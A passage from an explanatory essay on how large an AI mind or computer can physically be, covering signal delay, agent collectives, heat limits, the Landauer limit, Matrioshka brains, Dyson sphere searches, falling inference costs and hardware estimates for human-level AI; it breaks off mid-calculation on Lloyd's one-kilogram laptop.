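
A mind could also keep its thinking in one place and its knowledge somewhere else. *Subjective Relativity* describes a mind running a billion times as fast as a human. Its core would have to fit inside a desktop computer, but it could use a much larger store of knowledge with some delay. At the post's clock speed of 100 billion cycles a second, light travels only 3 millimetres per cycle, so a core that synchronised every cycle would have to be even smaller.

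The less often the core uses the store, the farther away the store can be. Suppose a mind runs a million times as fast as a human and sits idle while it waits for each answer. A request to a store 2 kilometres away would take 20 microseconds for the round trip through fibre, which would feel like 20 seconds. If the mind made one request in every hour of its own time, it would lose about 0.6 per cent of its thinking time. A request to the other side of the Earth would feel like 2.3 days, and the mind would lose the same share if it made one request in every year of its own time, which is 32 seconds on an ordinary clock.

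This design makes very large systems more plausible, since most stored information isn't needed immediately. But it supports a large memory more than a large mind, because being able to retrieve information from a distant store does not necessarily make that store part of the mind.

### Collectives and teams of AI agents

Bostrom's "collective superintelligence" is a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any existing mind or organisation across many general fields. It does not need to be a single mind. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, explains that such a system is especially good at tasks its members can divide up. Its owners can improve it by adding members or organising them better.

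Distance matters less to a collective, but some tasks are hard to divide. The guide gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person who worked ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching separately would be only a little faster than one.

Organisations are also slower than their members. A shop employee can react at once when somebody steals chewing gum, but the company may have spent months or years developing the procedures that put the employee there. A company therefore resembles Sandberg's hierarchy, with quick decisions at the bottom and slow planning at the top, although few people would call it one mind.

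Adding members to a collective may bring small returns. In the discussion below the guide, one commenter reports that the number of significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, and blames poor organisation. Others reply that earlier scientists had already made the easiest discoveries. Either explanation could account for the decline, so it is weak evidence about how well a collective of AI systems would grow.

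Present teams of AI agents, which exchange text and files, are collectives of this kind. If an agent in Texas spends ten seconds writing a 1,000-word message to another in Tokyo, and the signal takes 50 milliseconds, the delay ratio is:

0.05 ÷ 10 = 0.005

That ratio is far below the brain's, which is about one. By this measure alone, a team of agents spread around the world would be more unified than a human brain.

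The result shows why delay alone is not enough to define one mind. The message is about 6 kilobytes. In the same ten seconds, the GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack could exchange more than 2,000 terabytes, over 300 billion times as much. Agents in a team share conclusions, while the chips running one copy share almost every intermediate result. Wherever its members are, the team is loosely coupled because they need to exchange so little.

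But unlike human teammates, copies of the same AI model start with the same weights, so they have the same knowledge and similar habits without having to communicate. Bostrom expects copying to make it easier for group members to share goals, and Tegmark suggests that AIs able to copy one another's memories might have a weaker sense of being separate individuals. Today's agents can still work against one another when they have different instructions or have read different files.

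Some philosophers take the idea of a worldwide mind seriously. *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) considers whether AI systems are forming a "global brain", and whether people "wired in" to it would have minds that extend beyond their heads. A message can reach the other side of the Earth in about the time of a human reaction, so signal delay does not rule out a global brain. A stronger objection is that today's AI systems mostly work for different owners on unrelated tasks and exchange very little information with one another.

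## How do heat and energy limit the size of a computer?

A computer makes heat throughout its volume but loses it only through its surface, so the larger it is, the less heat each cubic metre can produce. A solid ball with the power density of a human brain could be only about 36 centimetres wide if it had no pumps and stayed at 77 °C. Coolant, outside radiators and slower circuits allow larger machines. But a planet-sized computer would have to run slowly or consist mostly of storage, and one built around a star would gain little from extra size.

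### The largest ball that cools itself

Suppose a ball of radius R produces P watts of heat per cubic metre, and its surface is at T kelvin (degrees above absolute zero). A perfectly black surface radiates σT⁴ watts per square metre, where σ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. When the temperature is steady, the ball radiates as much heat as it produces:

P × 4/3 × πR³ = 4πR² × σT⁴

R = 3σT⁴ ÷ P

Sandberg's post *Just how efficient can a Jupiter brain be?* uses this formula with a temperature of 3,600 K, above which molecular matter melts. The largest ball producing 100 watts per cubic centimetre, slightly more than current processors produce, would have a radius of about 29 centimetres. At the human brain's 14,300 watts per cubic metre, the radius would be 2 kilometres.

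Ordinary chips would fail long before 3,600 K. The table repeats the calculation for 350 K (77 °C), a realistic temperature for electronics.

| | Watts per cubic metre | Largest radius at 350 K | Largest radius at 3,600 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 14,300 | 18 centimetres | 2 kilometres |
| AI rack | about 100,000 | 2.6 centimetres | 290 metres |
| Processor chip | 100,000,000 | 0.026 millimetres | 29 centimetres |

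A ball's maximum radius grows with the fourth power of its operating temperature, so a ball that could run twice as hot could be 16 times as wide, with about 4,100 times the volume.

The formula also assumes that heat reaches the surface easily. In a solid ball, the centre has to be hotter than the surface by:

temperature difference = P × R² ÷ (6 × thermal conductivity)

Diamond is one of the best conductors of heat, at about 2,000 watts per metre per kelvin. In a diamond ball with the brain's power density and a radius of 18 centimetres, the centre would be only 0.04 degrees hotter than the surface. With a radius of 2 kilometres, the difference would be nearly 5 million degrees. The larger ball would melt unless pumps moved the heat outwards.

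A planet-sized computer with a radius of 6,000 kilometres could produce about 5 watts of heat per cubic metre at 3,600 K. At 350 K it could produce less than half a milliwatt per cubic metre, over 30 million times less than a brain produces in the same volume.

### Pipes and radiators

Coolant can carry heat out of a large machine, but the pipes take up room. The pipes at any depth have to carry all the heat produced further in, so they need more and more space towards the surface. Sandberg's post describes this with an equation for V, the volume of computing hardware inside radius R:

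rate at which V grows with R = 4πR² − (P × V ÷ X)

The first term is the area of a thin layer at that radius. The second is the area the pipes need if each square metre of pipe carries X watts. In a large ball, the share of the volume left for computing is roughly 3X ÷ (P × R), so making the ball ten times as wide cuts that share to a tenth.

The post assumes that a square metre of pipe carries 100,000 watts. It also assumes that the computer uses quantum-dot logic, a proposed kind of circuit that represents bits by the positions of electrons and would produce about 62,000 watts of heat per cubic metre. The table shows the results for circuits running at full speed and for circuits slowed enough to produce a thousandth of the heat.

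| Radius at full speed | Radius with a thousandth of the heat | Share of the volume left for computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 metre | 1 kilometre | 86% |
| 10 metres | 10 kilometres | 35% |
| 100 metres | 100 kilometres | 5% |
| 1 kilometre | 1,000 kilometres | 0.5% |

The post gives about 0.1 per cent for the full-speed ball with a radius of one kilometre, but its own equation gives 0.5.

Once heat reaches the computer's surface, it still has to be removed. A ball-shaped computer with a radius of one kilometre, built from hardware as power-dense as a brain, would be 2 per cent computing hardware and 98 per cent pipes. It would produce about 1.2 terawatts of heat, equal to a third of the world's electricity generation. Flat radiators at 350 K, like those on satellites, would have to cover about 730 square kilometres to shed that heat, nearly 60 times the ball's surface area. Sandberg's 1999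 paper suggests putting such radiators in orbit around a planet-sized computer and connecting them to it with pipes.

Pumping the coolant also takes energy. The futurist Robert Bradbury estimated that a planet-sized computer would spend more than 99.999 per cent of its power on pumping (*Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, 1999). Even a one-cubic-centimetre computer using 100,000 watts would spend tens of per cent of its power on the pumps. These figures assume extremely dense hardware, based on the engineer Eric Drexler's designs for mechanical computers with molecule-sized parts. In *Reversible computing & MBrains* (1999), Bradbury quotes Drexler's warning that a cubic metre of such hardware would produce about 10¹² watts, more than any cooling system could remove.

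Slower hardware would need far less pumping. Superfluid helium, which flows without friction, might also help, but Bradbury's estimate leaves it out. According to the figures in Sandberg's post, a square metre of pipe filled with superfluid helium would carry about 12,000 watts, an eighth of the amount assumed in the table, and the machine would have to stay below about 2 K.

### The least heat that erasing a bit can produce

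Better hardware would produce less heat, but physics sets a minimum for ordinary computing. Erasing a bit turns two possible states, 0 and 1, into one. That reduces the disorder, or entropy, of the memory. Total entropy cannot fall, so the computer has to release at least enough heat to make up for it:

least heat per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.69. This minimum is called the Landauer limit, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer. It is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at a room temperature of 300 K, and a thirtieth of that at 10 K.

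A refrigerator cannot provide this saving. Keeping a computer at 10 K in surroundings at 300 K takes at least 29 joules of work for every joule of heat removed. Including that work, erasing a bit takes at least 30 times the energy limit at 10 K, which equals the limit at 300 K. Only a computer in cold surroundings, with radiators large enough to keep it cold, can benefit.

Today's hardware is far from the limit. A Vera Rubin rack drawing 180 kilowatts uses about 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules for each eight-bit operation. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) estimates that an operation on eight-bit numbers erases between 8 and 24 bits. The rack therefore uses 2 million to 6 million times the minimum energy needed to erase those bits at room temperature. If efficiency kept improving by 40 per cent a year, chips would take more than 40 years to reach the limit.

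Even with perfect efficiency, a planet-sized processor that cools itself would be slow for its volume. A ball with a radius of 6,000 kilometres at 350 K could erase about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ bits per second in each cubic metre, enough for about 1 per cent of the arithmetic that a Vera Rubin rack does in the same space. The planet would still do far more in total, because its volume is about 10²¹ cubic metres.

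### Computing without erasing

A computer can avoid the Landauer limit if it doesn't erase anything. An operation is reversible if its output contains enough information to recover its input. Adding 3 and 5 and keeping only the 8 is irreversible, because 8 could also have come from 2 and 6. Keeping the 8 and the 3 is reversible, because subtraction recovers the 5.

Any ordinary computation has a reversible version that needs somewhat more time and memory. The computer saves its intermediate results, copies the final answer and then runs the calculation backwards to clear its working memory. Bradbury points out that running the calculation backwards takes time, and that the extra circuits make chips larger and signals slower.

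Real reversible circuits would still produce some heat through friction or electrical resistance, but much less if they ran slowly. In Sandberg's post, the heat produced per second falls with the square of the speed. Circuits running at about 3 per cent of full speed produce a thousandth of the heat, so a ball that cools itself can be a thousand times as wide. At 3,600 K, the radius of a quantum-dot computer would grow from about 460 metres to 460 kilometres:

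volume: 1,000³ = 1 billion times as large

total computing: 1 billion × 0.032 ≈ 32 million times as much

The larger machine does far more computing overall and uses about a thirtieth of the energy per operation, but it needs a billion times as much material and each part runs more slowly. It is also less unified, because it is 1,000 times as wide but its slower circuits can stay synchronised over distances only about 30 times as long.

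Some erasing is unavoidable. Correcting an error is irreversible, because many wrong states have to become the same right one. A computer that takes in unpredictable information also has to erase some of it eventually, or its memory will fill up.

Zeus, the 9,000-kilometre diamond sphere in Sandberg's 1999 paper, shows how tight this restriction can be. It would run at 4 K, barely warmer than the 3 K that Sandberg uses for the background radiation in space, so it could radiate only about 10¹⁰ watts. That is enough to erase 2.6 × 10³² bits per second. By Sandberg's estimates, Zeus could perform up to 10⁴⁹ operations per second and store up to 10⁴⁷ bits. At those limits, it could erase only one bit for every 40 million billion operations, and clearing its whole memory would take about 12 million years.

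Sandberg concludes in his post that processors tend to be "hot and small". Asteroid-sized computers would be much easier to build than planet-sized ones, which would have to use reversible computing or consist mostly of storage. The calculations support this for solid bodies. A computer can avoid this heat limit by spreading out so that every part has its own radiator, and the largest proposed computers would be spread around a star.

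### Bradbury's Matrioshka brain

The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, about 2 billion times as much as reaches the Earth. A Dyson sphere, a swarm of structures around the Sun, could capture most of this. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains* (1999), Bradbury proposed a computer made of several such swarms, one inside another. He named it a Matrioshka brain after Russian nesting dolls.

The innermost layer would run on starlight and radiate its waste heat outwards. The second layer would run on that heat and radiate its own waste heat, at a lower temperature, to the third, and so on. Each layer would use materials suited to its temperature, with heat-resistant ones such as titanium carbide near the star and superconductors far from it. According to *A minor point on the history of Matrioshka Brains*, part of the inspiration was microbiology, where one organism can live on what another produces.

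Bradbury expected a single layer to use about 30 per cent of the star's energy and nested layers to use 80 to 90 per cent. He estimated that the whole machine would have at least a thousand trillion times the thinking capacity of all humanity.

There are three main arguments for cold outer layers. The Landauer limit is lower there, so each joule can erase more bits. Superconducting circuits work there without refrigerators. Cold layers also suit long-term storage, which Bradbury expected to take up more of the machine as it aged. *Type III Societies (Apparently) Do Not Exist* (Lacki, 2016) describes how builders could keep adding layers until the outermost was almost as cold as the background radiation.

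Sandberg calculated that the best temperature for a single shell is 6 K, which would put the shell about 4,500 times as far from the Sun as the Earth is. Sandberg considered this far too large to be practical, because of the material required and the 26 days that light from the Sun would take to reach it.

Wei Dai, another participant in the 1999 discussions, questioned whether energy collection, computing and erasing should happen in the same place. Dai suggested a cold central computer that erased no bits itself but sent them to distant sites, perhaps near black holes, to be erased. Bradbury found the use of black holes interesting but thought a single central computer would use up its power pumping coolant.

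### Do nested shells help?

The astronomer Jason Wright calculated the most computing that a star's light could support. Wright (2023), in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors*, treats a Dyson sphere as a thin shell of satellites, each with a collector facing the star and a radiator facing away. He assumes that the shell captures all the starlight and eventually radiates it all as heat. He also assumes one-way optical devices that stop heat from flowing back to the star, and ignores the faint radiation from deep space. The calculation has three steps:

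1. The shell radiates as much energy as it receives, which fixes its temperature. A shell four times as far away is half as hot.
2. Heat radiation from the cool shell carries away more entropy than the starlight brings in. The difference is the most entropy that the computers can create.
3. Erasing a bit creates at least k × ln 2 of entropy, which gives the maximum number of erasures per second.

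For a star with luminosity L and surface temperature T*, and a shell at temperature T, the result is:

erasures per second = 4/3 × L ÷ (k × T × ln 2) × (1 − T ÷ T*)

The last bracket is the Carnot efficiency, the largest share of heat that any engine can turn into useful work. The general Carnot formula in Wright's paper has its two temperatures swapped, but the later results use the correct version.

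The table applies the formula to the Sun. One astronomical unit (au) is the Earth's distance from the Sun. The last column gives the amount of material needed for a shell one centimetre thick, based on Wright's estimate that such a shell at 1 au would have about the mass of the Earth.

| Radius of the shell | Temperature | Erasures per second | Material (Earth masses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 au | 1,240 K | 3.4 × 10⁴⁶ | 0.01 |
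| 1 au | 394 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁷ | 1 |
| 10 au | 125 K | 4.2 × 10⁴⁷ | 100 |
| 100 au | 39 K | 1.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 10,000 |
| 1,000 au | 12 K | 4.3 × 10⁴⁸ | 1,000,000 |

Doubling the radius of a large shell quadruples its area but lowers its temperature only by a factor of √2, so the shell can do about 1.4 times as much computing. Doubling the computing takes 16 times the material. A shell at 1,000 au would do 34 times as much computing as one at 1 au but would need a million times the material, or about three times the mass of the Sun.

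These figures count erased bits, and one arithmetic operation can erase many. *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones* (Scharf and Witkowski, 2023) puts the limit for a star like the Sun at about 10⁴⁴ FLOP per second. That would be enough for a million trillion training runs per second, each using 10²⁶ FLOP.

Wright then adds a second shell inside the first. If the inner shell is at temperature T₁ and the outer one at T₂, the numbers of erasures are proportional to:

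inner shell: 1 ÷ T₁ − 1 ÷ T*

outer shell: 1 ÷ T₂ − 1 ÷ T₁

total: 1 ÷ T₂ − 1 ÷ T*

In a Matrioshka brain, the total amount of computation doesn't depend on the inner shell's temperature and equals what the outer shell could do alone. With less efficient engines, adding an inner shell reduces the total. Wright concludes that Matrioshka brains are not the best design for computing at the Landauer limit.

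However, this conclusion applies only to nearly perfect computers. Wright notes that nesting might help computers that use much more than the minimum energy per operation, if the energy they need doesn't depend on temperature. Each layer turns the energy it uses back into heat, and the next layer can reuse part of it. Today's chips are much closer to this case, since they use millions of times the minimum.

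A single shell at 300 K around a star with a surface temperature of 6,000 K could extract useful work equal to 95 per cent of the star's output. Adding an inner shell at 1,000 K would raise the total to 153 per cent for less than 1 per cent more area. Five shells at temperatures from 1,000 K down to 10 K would reach 356 per cent, but the coldest would need an enormous amount of material. Bradbury's idea therefore works for a few warm layers of imperfect computers, though those in the inner layer would have to run at 1,000 K.

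### Small and hot, or large and cold?

Builders with too little material to surround a star do best to place it close to the star, because the extra light panels receive there outweighs the advantage of being colder farther out. Wright finds that the best distance for a single satellite doing useful work is only about 1.6 times the star's radius. Most materials would melt there, so in practice the best distance is the closest one the hardware can survive.

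A complete shell around the Sun at 1,000 K would have a radius of about 0.15 au. It would need 1/42 as much material as a shell at 1 au but could do more than a third as much computing. Wright therefore expects Dyson spheres to be small and hot unless obtaining material takes almost no effort.

In an earlier review, Wright (2020) was more favourable to large, cold spheres for computing, because they extract more work from starlight and need less energy per erased bit. But Wright also warned that doubling the computing would take 16 times the material, and considered temperatures near that of deep space very unlikely. In 2023, Wright corrected the formula for computing, which had left out a factor of 4/3. Heat radiation carries a third more entropy than its energy divided by its temperature, so a sphere can erase a third more bits than the 2020 formula allowed. The correction is the same at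 every size, so doubling the computing still takes 16 times the material.

In *Slysh haloes* (2026), the astronomer Michael Garrett accepts Wright's formulas but questions whether material would be scarce. He argues that a civilisation short of energy would want the most computing per joule, which favours low temperatures. He proposes sparse swarms of thin film at 5 to 28 K, about 100 to 3,000 au from a star like the Sun. At 12 K, film weighing 5 grams per square metre could radiate away the heat from humanity's present power use with a fifth of the mass of Halley's comet. Radiating the Sun's whole output at that temperature would take about 0.4 times the mass of Jupiter.

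Garrett shows that very large, cold machines might need less material than Wright's argument suggests. But a sparse swarm leaves most of the starlight unused, so its builders are not short of energy. At 550 au, where the temperature is about 12 K, sunlight is 300,000 times weaker than at 1 au, while each joule can erase only 23 times as many bits. A square metre of film could therefore do about 13,000 times as much computing at 1 au as at 550 au. Moving outwards makes sense mainly after the builders have captured most of the star's light, or if they want to avoid crowding the inner planets.

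Garrett describes a proposal that advanced civilisations are lying dormant until the universe cools, because each joule can erase more bits at lower temperatures. Critics reply that the universe already has plenty of places to dump entropy, so waiting would gain them nothing.

### What it would take to build

Builders would need a swarm of satellites, each in its own orbit, because a solid shell would not stay in place around the star. Wright's 2020 review shows that the star's gravitational pull on a perfect shell cancels out wherever the star is inside it, so nothing would stop a nudged shell from drifting into the star.

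Sandberg uses a figure of about 1.7 × 10²⁶ kilograms for the material in the solar system outside the Sun, excluding hydrogen and helium. That is about 28 Earth masses, enough for a shell one centimetre thick around the Sun at about 5 au. Using it would mean taking planets apart, and the Sun gives off enough energy to do this to Jupiter in less than 1,000 years, according to Wright's review. A very thin film would need less material, but sunlight would blow away any film lighter than about 0.8 grams per square metre.

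Wright estimated in 2023 that humanity had put roughly 0.1 square kilometres of solar panels into Earth orbit, enough to block about a ten-million-trillionth of the Sun's light. If the power used by data centres kept growing by 17 per cent a year, it would match the Sun's total output in about 230 years, or in 53 years if it doubled every year. Doubling every year would require a kind of automated industry that nobody has built yet.

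Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that hardly anyone has worked out how hard it would be to build a Dyson sphere, even with advanced AI. One exception is Damon Binder's analysis of a simple solar power system built by robots, which found that the system could double in size within weeks. So little engineering analysis supports confident claims that AI would build Dyson spheres within a few years.

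### Searches for Dyson spheres

The physicist Freeman Dyson suggested in 1960 that astronomers could find such structures by their waste heat, because a star surrounded by warm machinery would give off more infrared light than normal. Dust around a star has the same effect, so the extra infrared light alone is not enough to identify one.

Early searches for Dyson spheres used data from IRAS, an infrared satellite. Wright's 2020 review describes one search that found no good candidates among 384 nearby Sun-like stars, and another whose four best candidates were probably distant red giants. Searches for whole galaxies full of Dyson spheres have found no good candidates either.

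The largest recent search, Project Hephaistos, examined about 5 million stars within 300 parsecs (about 1,000 light years). In 2024, it reported seven candidates, all M dwarfs, which are small, cool stars. Their extra infrared light suggested material at 100 to 300 K.

Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026), in *Project Hephaistos*, used the James Webb Space Telescope to look at two of the Dyson sphere candidates. In both cases, the extra light came from a distant galaxy almost directly behind the star. Each galaxy appeared about one arcsecond (1/3,600 of a degree) from the star, too close to distinguish in the blurrier images from the earlier WISE satellite. A Dyson sphere as warm as these candidates seemed to be would lie within 1 au of its star, much too close to appear as a separate object.

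The remaining candidates may well have the same explanation. Zackrisson and colleagues cite an analysis showing that for most of the seven, the infrared light is slightly off-centre from the star. Other astronomers have found radio emission, which M dwarfs rarely produce, near several of them. *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates* (2026) cites an estimate that dusty galaxies are common enough for chance alignments to account for all seven. Astronomers have since found three more candidates, and a companion paper, *Project Hephaistos – III* (2026), examines all ten stars, none of which is a confirmed Dyson sphere.

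This result is weak evidence about how large computers can become, because there may be nobody nearby to build them. The searches could also have missed cold machines, because they mostly covered temperatures between 100 and 600 K, while Garrett's swarms would radiate at much longer wavelengths. Garrett calculates that astronomers could reanalyse existing far-infrared surveys of nearby stars to detect cold machinery giving off about 10²⁰ watts, less than a millionth of the Sun's output.

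## Why might advanced AI be compact instead?

The human brain shows that general reasoning can fit into 1.4 litres and run on 20 watts. The amount of hardware needed for a given AI ability is also shrinking fast, and a gaming PC can run models about as good as the best ones from a year or two earlier. Advanced AI may therefore fit into small machines. So far, though, companies have used these efficiency gains to do more computing, and the largest data centres have kept growing.

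Arguments about the size of future AI often mix up three questions, which have different answers today.

| Question | Example today | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest system that reaches a given ability? | One gaming graphics card, for the test scores of the best models 6 to 12 months earlier | Shrinking |
| What is the largest system anyone builds? | Colossus 2, with 1,246 megawatts of IT power | Growing |
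| What is the typical system in use? | One copy of a model on a few accelerators in a shared data centre | Uncertain |

Nearly all the evidence for compact AI is about the smallest system.

### How fast a given ability gets cheaper

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by about 47 per cent every three months:

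1 ÷ 0.53⁴ ≈ 13-fold a year

In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75 per cent on a PhD-level science exam for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna achieved the same score for 0.04 cents a question, about 725 times less.

The price falls fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 75-fold a year, and the rate slows to 4.7-fold two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall comes from lower profit margins rather than from using less hardware.

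Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the cost falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and cites earlier studies that found factors from about 3 to 1,000, depending on the test and the score. Even a fivefold annual fall would cut the cost 125-fold in three years.

Energy is a better guide to physical size than price. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, measured accuracy and power while running small models on several kinds of chip. Between 2023 and 2025, correct answers per joule rose 18-fold, or about 4.2-fold a year. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 5.9. Energy per answer is therefore falling quickly, but much more slowly than price, which is falling 13-fold a year.

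### What one machine can do

In August 2025, Epoch AI compared the best models that fit on one gaming card with the best models of any size. The card was NVIDIA's RTX 5090, which cost less than $2,500 and has 32 gigabytes of memory. The largest model that fits has about 40 billion parameters, stored at roughly four bits each:

22 gigabytes of weights + 7 of working data + 2 of other software = 31 gigabytes

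The table shows how far these models were behind the best available.

| Measure | Average delay |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (a combination of tests) | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro (questions on many subjects) | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond (PhD-level science) | 7.4 months |
| LM Arena (users' preferences between answers) | 12.4 months |

The real delay is probably longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular tests. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate the gap between open-weight models, which anyone can download, and closed ones by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied here, the delay would be one to two years.

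The 40-billion-parameter limit also assumes a fairly short text of about 8,000 tokens. With 20,000 tokens, the working data would grow to about 16 gigabytes and leave room for only 25 billion parameters. This matters for agents, which may work through long documents and keep records of what they have done.

*Are local LLMs worth it?* (Hegghammer, 2026) describes an academic's experience of running models at home on two used graphics cards with 48 gigabytes of memory in total. The best model that runs fast enough on them has 27 billion parameters. Hegghammer considers it stronger than any ChatGPT model from before 2025, and estimates that it could do 70 per cent of the jobs for which he uses agents. But the gap between home and data-centre models widened in late 2025, when the ability to use tools became important. This is one user's judgement, but it is consistent with home models lagging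 data-centre models by up to two years.

A bigger hardware budget shortens the lag behind closed models. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models of any size were only four months behind closed ones in 2026. A machine able to run the largest of them, such as Kimi K3, would still fit in a room and would cost £30,000 to £40,000 by Hegghammer's estimate.

Many requests don't need the best model. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested more than 20 small models on about a million questions, most of them real chat messages and reasoning problems. For 88.7 per cent of the questions, at least one of the models answered successfully. That figure assumes a perfect selector sends each question to a model that will get it right, so a user with only one model would do worse. In the study's comparison over time, the share that local models could handle rose from 23.2 per cent in 2023 to 71.3 per cent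 in 2025. The main results cover single questions, not the long tasks that agents do.

Models probably can't shrink indefinitely. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that below some number of parameters, a model is likely to be too small to be a strong general agent. It also warns that distilled models, which developers train to imitate larger ones, tend to be brittle and to do better on tests than on other work.

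Distillation also means that a small model can depend on a large one. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) says that some training improvements appear mainly in large runs. His hypothetical example is a method that makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but makes a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A model that fits on a desk may therefore have needed a data center campus to produce it.

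### Could human-level AI run on a gaming PC?

Advanced AI might be compact because it may need little hardware. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes considers artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can invent new science and technology as well as the mathematician John von Neumann could. He gives a 75 per cent chance that one high-end gaming PC from January 2023 could run such a system at human speed, once researchers have had about three years to make it efficient.

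His argument treats the brain's computing as an upper limit on what is necessary. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between neurons, each carrying at most about one signal per second on average:

10¹⁴ connections × 1 signal per second × 1 FLOP per signal = 10¹⁴ FLOP per second

The graphics card in Byrnes's example, an RTX 4090, can do about 8.3 × 10¹³ operations per second. Byrnes expects the true requirement to be much lower, because a program could use the brain's methods without imitating its neurons. Similarly, a laptop does far less work when it multiplies two numbers directly than when it simulates every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying them. Byrnes guesses that avoiding this kind of simulation would reduce the computation needed by a factor of about 100, but he doesn't justify the number.

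Memory is the weaker part of the argument. Byrnes estimated that a tenth of the brain's outer layer stores roughly what a language model knows, in about 10¹⁰ bits, so the whole layer would hold 10¹¹ bits, or around 10 gigabytes. In 2024, he raised the limit to 100 gigabytes after a reader reminded him of Kim Peek, who had supposedly memorised at least 9,000 books. Byrnes kept his original probabilities, but 100 gigabytes exceeds the card's 24 gigabytes. Storing that much would take five such cards, or a computer like the 128-gigabyte Apple machine that Saad-Falcon and colleagues used.

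Jacob Cannell, who has written at length on the physics of brains and computers, thinks Byrnes underestimates the memory by much more. In *Brain Efficiency*, Cannell counts the information in every connection:

2 × 10¹⁴ connections × 5 bits = 10¹⁵ bits, or 125 terabytes

One GPU could do the arithmetic, but storing the connections would take about 1,000 GPUs of the kind available in 2021. Those GPUs could run about 1,000 copies at once, because the copies would share the stored connections. The smallest system would draw about a megawatt, or about a kilowatt for each of the 1,000 copies. With today's hardware, the 125 terabytes of connections would fill the GPU memory of six or seven Vera Rubin racks.

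Byrnes replies that many of the brain's connections store the same information. For example, hundreds of thousands of small areas in the visual system may each have to learn to detect edges, while a computer can store one edge detector and use it everywhere.

A comment on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* raises a different problem. A graphics card reaches its advertised speed only when it multiplies large, full tables of numbers, but most of the brain's connections are inactive at any moment. If a card achieved only 1 per cent of its advertised speed on work with so many inactive connections, that would cancel the hundredfold saving Byrnes hopes for.

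Byrnes worries most that researchers will miss some principle that makes the brain efficient and use far more hardware to compensate. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median estimate of 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, 3,000 times Byrnes's estimate. But a Vera Rubin rack running at 40 per cent of its peak speed does 5 × 10¹⁷, so even the Metaculus estimate would take about three-fifths of a rack. Depending on which estimate is right, a human-level system would fit on a desk or in a small room, and none of these estimates requires a campus.

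Training may be harder to shrink. By Byrnes's estimate, raising a child to be a competent engineer at 20 takes about 20 times as much computing as one year of the engineer's work. For AI, he cites an estimate of several hundred million for the same ratio. Energy use shows a similar difference:

human brain: 20 watts × 20 years ≈ 3,500 kilowatt-hours

Grok 4's training computation on Vera Rubin racks ≈ 50 million kilowatt-hours

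The training run uses about 14,000 times as much energy as the growing brain, though the model also learns from far more text than a person could read. Byrnes has no good explanation for the gap. If researchers learned to close it, small machines could train advanced AI as well as run it.

### Is the brain already near the limit?

Cannell agrees that a human-level system can be small, but doubts that it could be much more efficient than a brain. He argues that the brain uses within about a factor of ten of the least energy possible for a computer of its size:

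1. Handling a bit reliably takes up to about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules, some 55 times the Landauer limit at room temperature.
2. An ordinary wire uses about that much energy for every nanometre a bit travels, because it behaves like a chain of tiny switches.
3. With the length of wiring in a brain and about 10 bits per second in each fibre, signalling needs roughly 1 watt.
4. The connections between neurons need another 0.1 to 1 watt for their calculations.
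5. The brain actually uses about 10 watts, by Cannell's estimate, which is half the usual figure.

He also estimates that the brain is perhaps ten times as wide as it needs to be. But a brain a tenth as wide that used the same power would reach about 1,180 K if it could lose heat only by radiation. Heat also limits speed. A computer like the brain that ran a million times as fast would need about 10 megawatts, and no known cooling system could remove that much heat from one litre.

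Byrnes disputes the second step. A nerve fibre moves a bit without erasing anything, so the Landauer limit sets no minimum on the energy this takes. Cannell's figure still matches the energy that wires in real chips use, which makes it a reasonable guide to ordinary electronics. Cannell accepts that light or superconducting wires could use less energy, but considers them impractical over the short distances inside a chip.

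Efficient hardware can also run an inefficient method. Cannell's comparison leaves out how well the brain's learned skills suit a particular task, and brains did not evolve to do science or programming. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who points out that a computer needs much less than an insect's brain to play chess better than any human. Christiano finds it conceivable that a system no more sophisticated than a crow, but built for science and engineering, would outperform people at both.

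A machine can be useful without matching the brain's efficiency. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a copy that draws one kilowatt all year would cost about $880, far less than a salary.

If Cannell is right, the limit on efficiency makes small human-level machines plausible but also makes large systems more likely. Once hardware is as efficient as a brain, its owners can get more computing only by adding machines and power. A billion human-level machines at a kilowatt each would draw a terawatt, more than a quarter of the world's current electricity generation.

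### Lloyd's one-kilogram laptop

Physics allows much smaller computers than any that engineers know how to build. In 2000, the physicist Seth Lloyd calculated the limits for an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. In quantum mechanics, the energy of a system determines how fast it can change from one distinguishable state to another:

operations per second = 4 × energy ÷ Planck's constant

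One kilogram contains about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules if all its mass counts as energy, and Planck's constant is 6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, so:

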